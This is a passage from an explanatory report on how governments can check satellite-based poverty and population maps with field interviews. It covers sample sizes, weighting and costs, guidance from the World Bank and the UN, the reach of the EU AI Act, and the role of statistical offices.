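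| Random sites | Margin on the average error | Margin on the poverty rate | Margin on exclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.24 | ±9 points | ±40 points |
| 100 | ±0.12 | ±5 points | ±20 points |
| 400 | ±0.06 | ±2 points | ±10 points |

Quadrupling the sample halves the margin of error. With 25 sites, a government can detect that a map is half a standard deviation too high, which would be a serious error. But only about five of those sites would be among the poorest villages, which is far too few to estimate reliably how many poor villages the programme would miss. Estimating that takes hundreds of sites.

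The figures assume that the sites are independent. If interviewers visit sites in groups to save on travel, neighbouring sites give some of the same information. Survey designers account for this with a number called the design effect. PMA, a programme of repeated household surveys, raises its sample size by a factor of up to three for this reason. With a design effect of 2, 100 sites give as much information as 50 independent ones, and the margin on the average error grows from 0.12 to 0.17.

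#### Enough remote places, and results for each group

A national average can hide a failure in one group. The early version of a 2026 population-mapping review in *Advances in Small Area Population Estimation* (Lazar, Boo and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of gridded population maps with counts from slums in eight large cities. On average the maps showed 48% of the true population, with a range from 8% to 147%. Slums are a small part of most countries' land and often of their samples, so these errors would barely change an overall score.

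If only 20 of 100 sites are remote, the margin on the average error for remote places is about ±0.26, too wide to be much use. A survey can give a small group more sites than its share and then weight the results back. The weighting is essential, as an example shows. Suppose a map selects 200 of a region's 1,000 villages for aid, and interviewers visit 50 of the selected villages and 50 of the others:

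- 35 of the 50 selected villages turn out to be poor, which implies 140 of the 200.
- 4 of the 50 rejected villages turn out to be poor, which implies 64 of the 800.

The map therefore misses about 64 of 204 poor villages, or 31%. Without the weights, the estimate would wrongly be 4 out of 39, or 10%. The estimate of 64 is very uncertain because it rests on four villages, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 150. If exclusion error is the main worry, most of the interviewers should go to places the map classified as not poor.

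The list used to choose survey sites can also undermine the check. Where the census is old, a survey team may choose its sites from a gridded population map instead. Settlements missing from that map cannot be selected, so a team using the sample to check the same map will not find them. In the most remote parts of Colombia, Google's building map was blank in 24% of inhabited areas. The sample should therefore include some squares that the map shows as empty.

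#### Timing, and what to report

The interviews should happen close to the date of the decision, since old labels lose accuracy. The same interviews can also improve the map, as a small census sample did for Tempov. But interviews used to correct a map can't also test it fairly. One remedy is to split the sites in half, correct the map with one half and test it on the other, then swap the halves and repeat.

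Checks against ground data should report whether a model's estimates are the right size as well as whether they rank places correctly. WorldPop's model for Zambia estimated the population in 2019, and the country held a census in 2022. Lazar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the model's estimates and the census counts across districts, and 0.95 across wards. Yet the census count fell inside the model's 95% interval in only five of ten provinces, 64% of districts and 52% of wards. In the other five provinces the census count was below the interval, even though the population should have grown in the three years between. The model's estimates there were therefore probably too high by more than the comparison shows, perhaps because it counted buildings where nobody lives. The census may also have missed people.

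### What a check costs, and where to send interviewers

Public figures give only a rough estimate of what a survey costs. Dividing the cancelled US contract by the 60 or so affected surveys gives about $4 million each, or about $130 per household in a survey of 30,000 households and $800 in a survey of 5,000. The contract also paid for shared standards and the archive, while countries and other donors paid for part of the fieldwork, so the true cost could be higher or lower. A visit for a proxy means test typically costs about $4, but those teams go door to door in one area instead of travelling between scattered villages.

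Checking 100 sites with 26 homes each would take 2,600 interviews, which would cost about $10,000 at the lowest of these prices and $340,000 at $130 per household. The Bangladesh programme described earlier paid out about $6.6 million, so even the higher figure would be about 5% of that amount. At the higher price, the check would make no sense for a $500,000 programme, and a smaller check or a different method would be better.

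For the same number of interviews, interviewing fewer people in each of more villages usually gives more information. Under the assumptions used above, 260 villages with ten homes each would give a margin of about ±0.08 on the average error, compared with ±0.12 for 100 villages with 26 homes each. Travel would cost more, and each village's average would be less reliable, which matters if the government wants to know whether a particular village is poor.

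Sites where the model is most uncertain are good places to collect new training data, and Lazar and colleagues recommend using maps of uncertainty to find them. The places left undecided by the system of Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues serve a similar purpose. But a sample of such sites is a poor test of accuracy, because it overstates the average error and leaves out places where the model is wrong despite low estimated uncertainty. A government with money for 150 sites might choose 100 at random for the test and 50 where the model's uncertainty is highest.

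### Guidance from the World Bank, the UN and donors

The World Bank had methods for mapping poverty long before satellite models existed. Its *Guidelines to Small Area Estimation for Poverty Mapping* (2022) covers the standard approach, which fits a model of household consumption to a survey and applies it to every household in a census. This requires a reasonably recent census, which the countries most interested in satellite maps often lack.

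In the World Bank working paper *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning* (2023), Paul Corral, who led that guide, and two co-authors examined how researchers check the newer maps. They treated a large 2015 Mexican survey as a census, which gave them a "true" poverty rate for every area, then drew repeated samples from it and compared several methods. Many studies check a map against the survey's own estimates for small areas, but those estimates are so noisy that this could lead to the wrong choice of method. Machine learning could rival the traditional approach when it had good data. A version that used only public geographic data, the closest to existing satellite maps, did poorly against the true rates and was no better at targeting aid.

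This is strong evidence about how to test maps, and a reason for caution about maps built on public data alone. But it comes from one middle-income country with excellent data, where the traditional methods could use a recent census. The comparison could come out differently in a country whose last census was 15 years ago.

The Asian Development Bank gives similar advice. The team behind the Maldives test wrote in Development Asia that satellite-based maps may do worse than conventional methods when the satellite data are poor. The team recommends local calibration and checks by communities. The project has also trained staff at national statistical offices in the methods.

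The main UN body is the Statistical Commission, an annual meeting of the world's chief statisticians. In March 2026 it adopted a new handbook on household surveys and stressed the need for practical guidance on small area estimation, geospatial data and AI, which suggests that countries still lack such guidance. Lazar and colleagues had urged the Commission the year before to consider guidance on modelled population estimates. The Commission also backed nationally owned health and demographic data and supported a new group on the AI-readiness of official statistics, which Rwanda's statistics institute will host. PARIS21's *Securing the future of demographic and health data* describes a plan to draw up a blueprint for country-led data systems in 2026 and 2027.

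None of this is binding. A government or charity can ignore every recommendation and still use a map to decide where its money goes.

### Does any binding rule cover choosing areas?

The most obvious candidate is the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the fields that count, including access to essential services, where it covers AI systems that authorities use to evaluate whether "natural persons" are eligible for public benefits. A model that scores phone subscribers one by one, as Togo's did, fits that description. A map that ranks villages evaluates places, a case the Act does not mention. A lawyer could argue that ranking villages amounts to evaluating people when everyone in a chosen village receives money and nobody outside does, but that reading is untested.

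The EU AI Act applies to organisations that provide or use AI systems in the EU, and to those elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. It could cover an aid agency based in Brussels, but it would not cover a ministry in Lomé or Lilongwe that runs its own programme.

If the Act did apply, two of its requirements would directly address the problems in this field. Article 10 requires training and test data to take account of the geographical setting in which the system will operate, which comes close to prohibiting developers from ignoring distribution shift. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or override its output.

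Neither duty is in force yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the start date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date.

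No binding EU or international rule appears to specifically address using a model to choose areas, though national laws on statistics or social assistance may cover some cases.

### What statistical offices can do

In most countries, the national statistical office is best placed to check a map. It holds the census, helps to run the household surveys, and can often go back to a village and ask again. It also has power over population figures, because a modelled total becomes official only if the government adopts it. Mali, Burkina Faso, Papua New Guinea and South Sudan have adopted such estimates for planning. Colombia's statistical office learned to run the models itself and used them to fill gaps in its census.

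The office often has no formal role in wealth and electricity maps. A charity can download a wealth map and use it to choose districts without consulting the office. Even when the office is involved, it may not be neutral, as the dispute in Papua New Guinea showed. An office can also be right to refuse a figure, because it has to defend that figure in public. Tatem argues that officials need to understand why a model gave its answer as well as whether the answer is accurate.

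In September 2026, Tatem, Boo and colleagues reviewed the field in *Advances in small area population estimation*. They concluded that the methods have matured and that the main obstacles are increasingly institutional, according to WorldPop's summary, *New Ways to Count Populations When the Census Falls Short* (2026). Countries need trained staff, stronger statistical systems and the confidence to own and maintain the estimates. Wardrop et al. had already stressed political and operational hurdles in *Spatially disaggregated population estimates* (2018).

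The argument has considerable merit. In Papua New Guinea, for example, the next step is a comparison that the statistical office already has the data to make. But several of the review's authors build these maps, and the review's conclusion concerns population estimates, for which teams can count people in sample areas. The methods still fail in slums and under forest. Wealth mapping has larger technical problems, since no model has reliably estimated a country's level of wealth without local data.

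The technical and institutional obstacles are also hard to separate. Some interviews in the right places would fix most of the technical failures in this field, but an institution has to send the interviewers.

Where no benchmark exists, WorldPop works with statistical offices and compares the model's output with field observations and local knowledge. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do when the model and the local evidence disagree. A check has little effect unless someone agrees beforehand which results would change the decision. A ministry could decide, for instance, to correct the map if the average error exceeds 0.2 standard deviations, and to use the latest survey instead if the map misses more than 40% of the poorest places. It would then need a sample large enough to measure both.

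People in a rejected area are less able than the ministry to challenge the map. When Togo chose 100 cantons by satellite, the latest national survey included an average of about 16 households in each of the other 297, which gave residents little evidence to argue that the map was wrong. A programme could set aside money to interview households in any area that contests its ranking. If 20 cantons had contested theirs and the government had interviewed 26 households in each, it would have needed 520 interviews, fewer than a tenth of the number in that survey.
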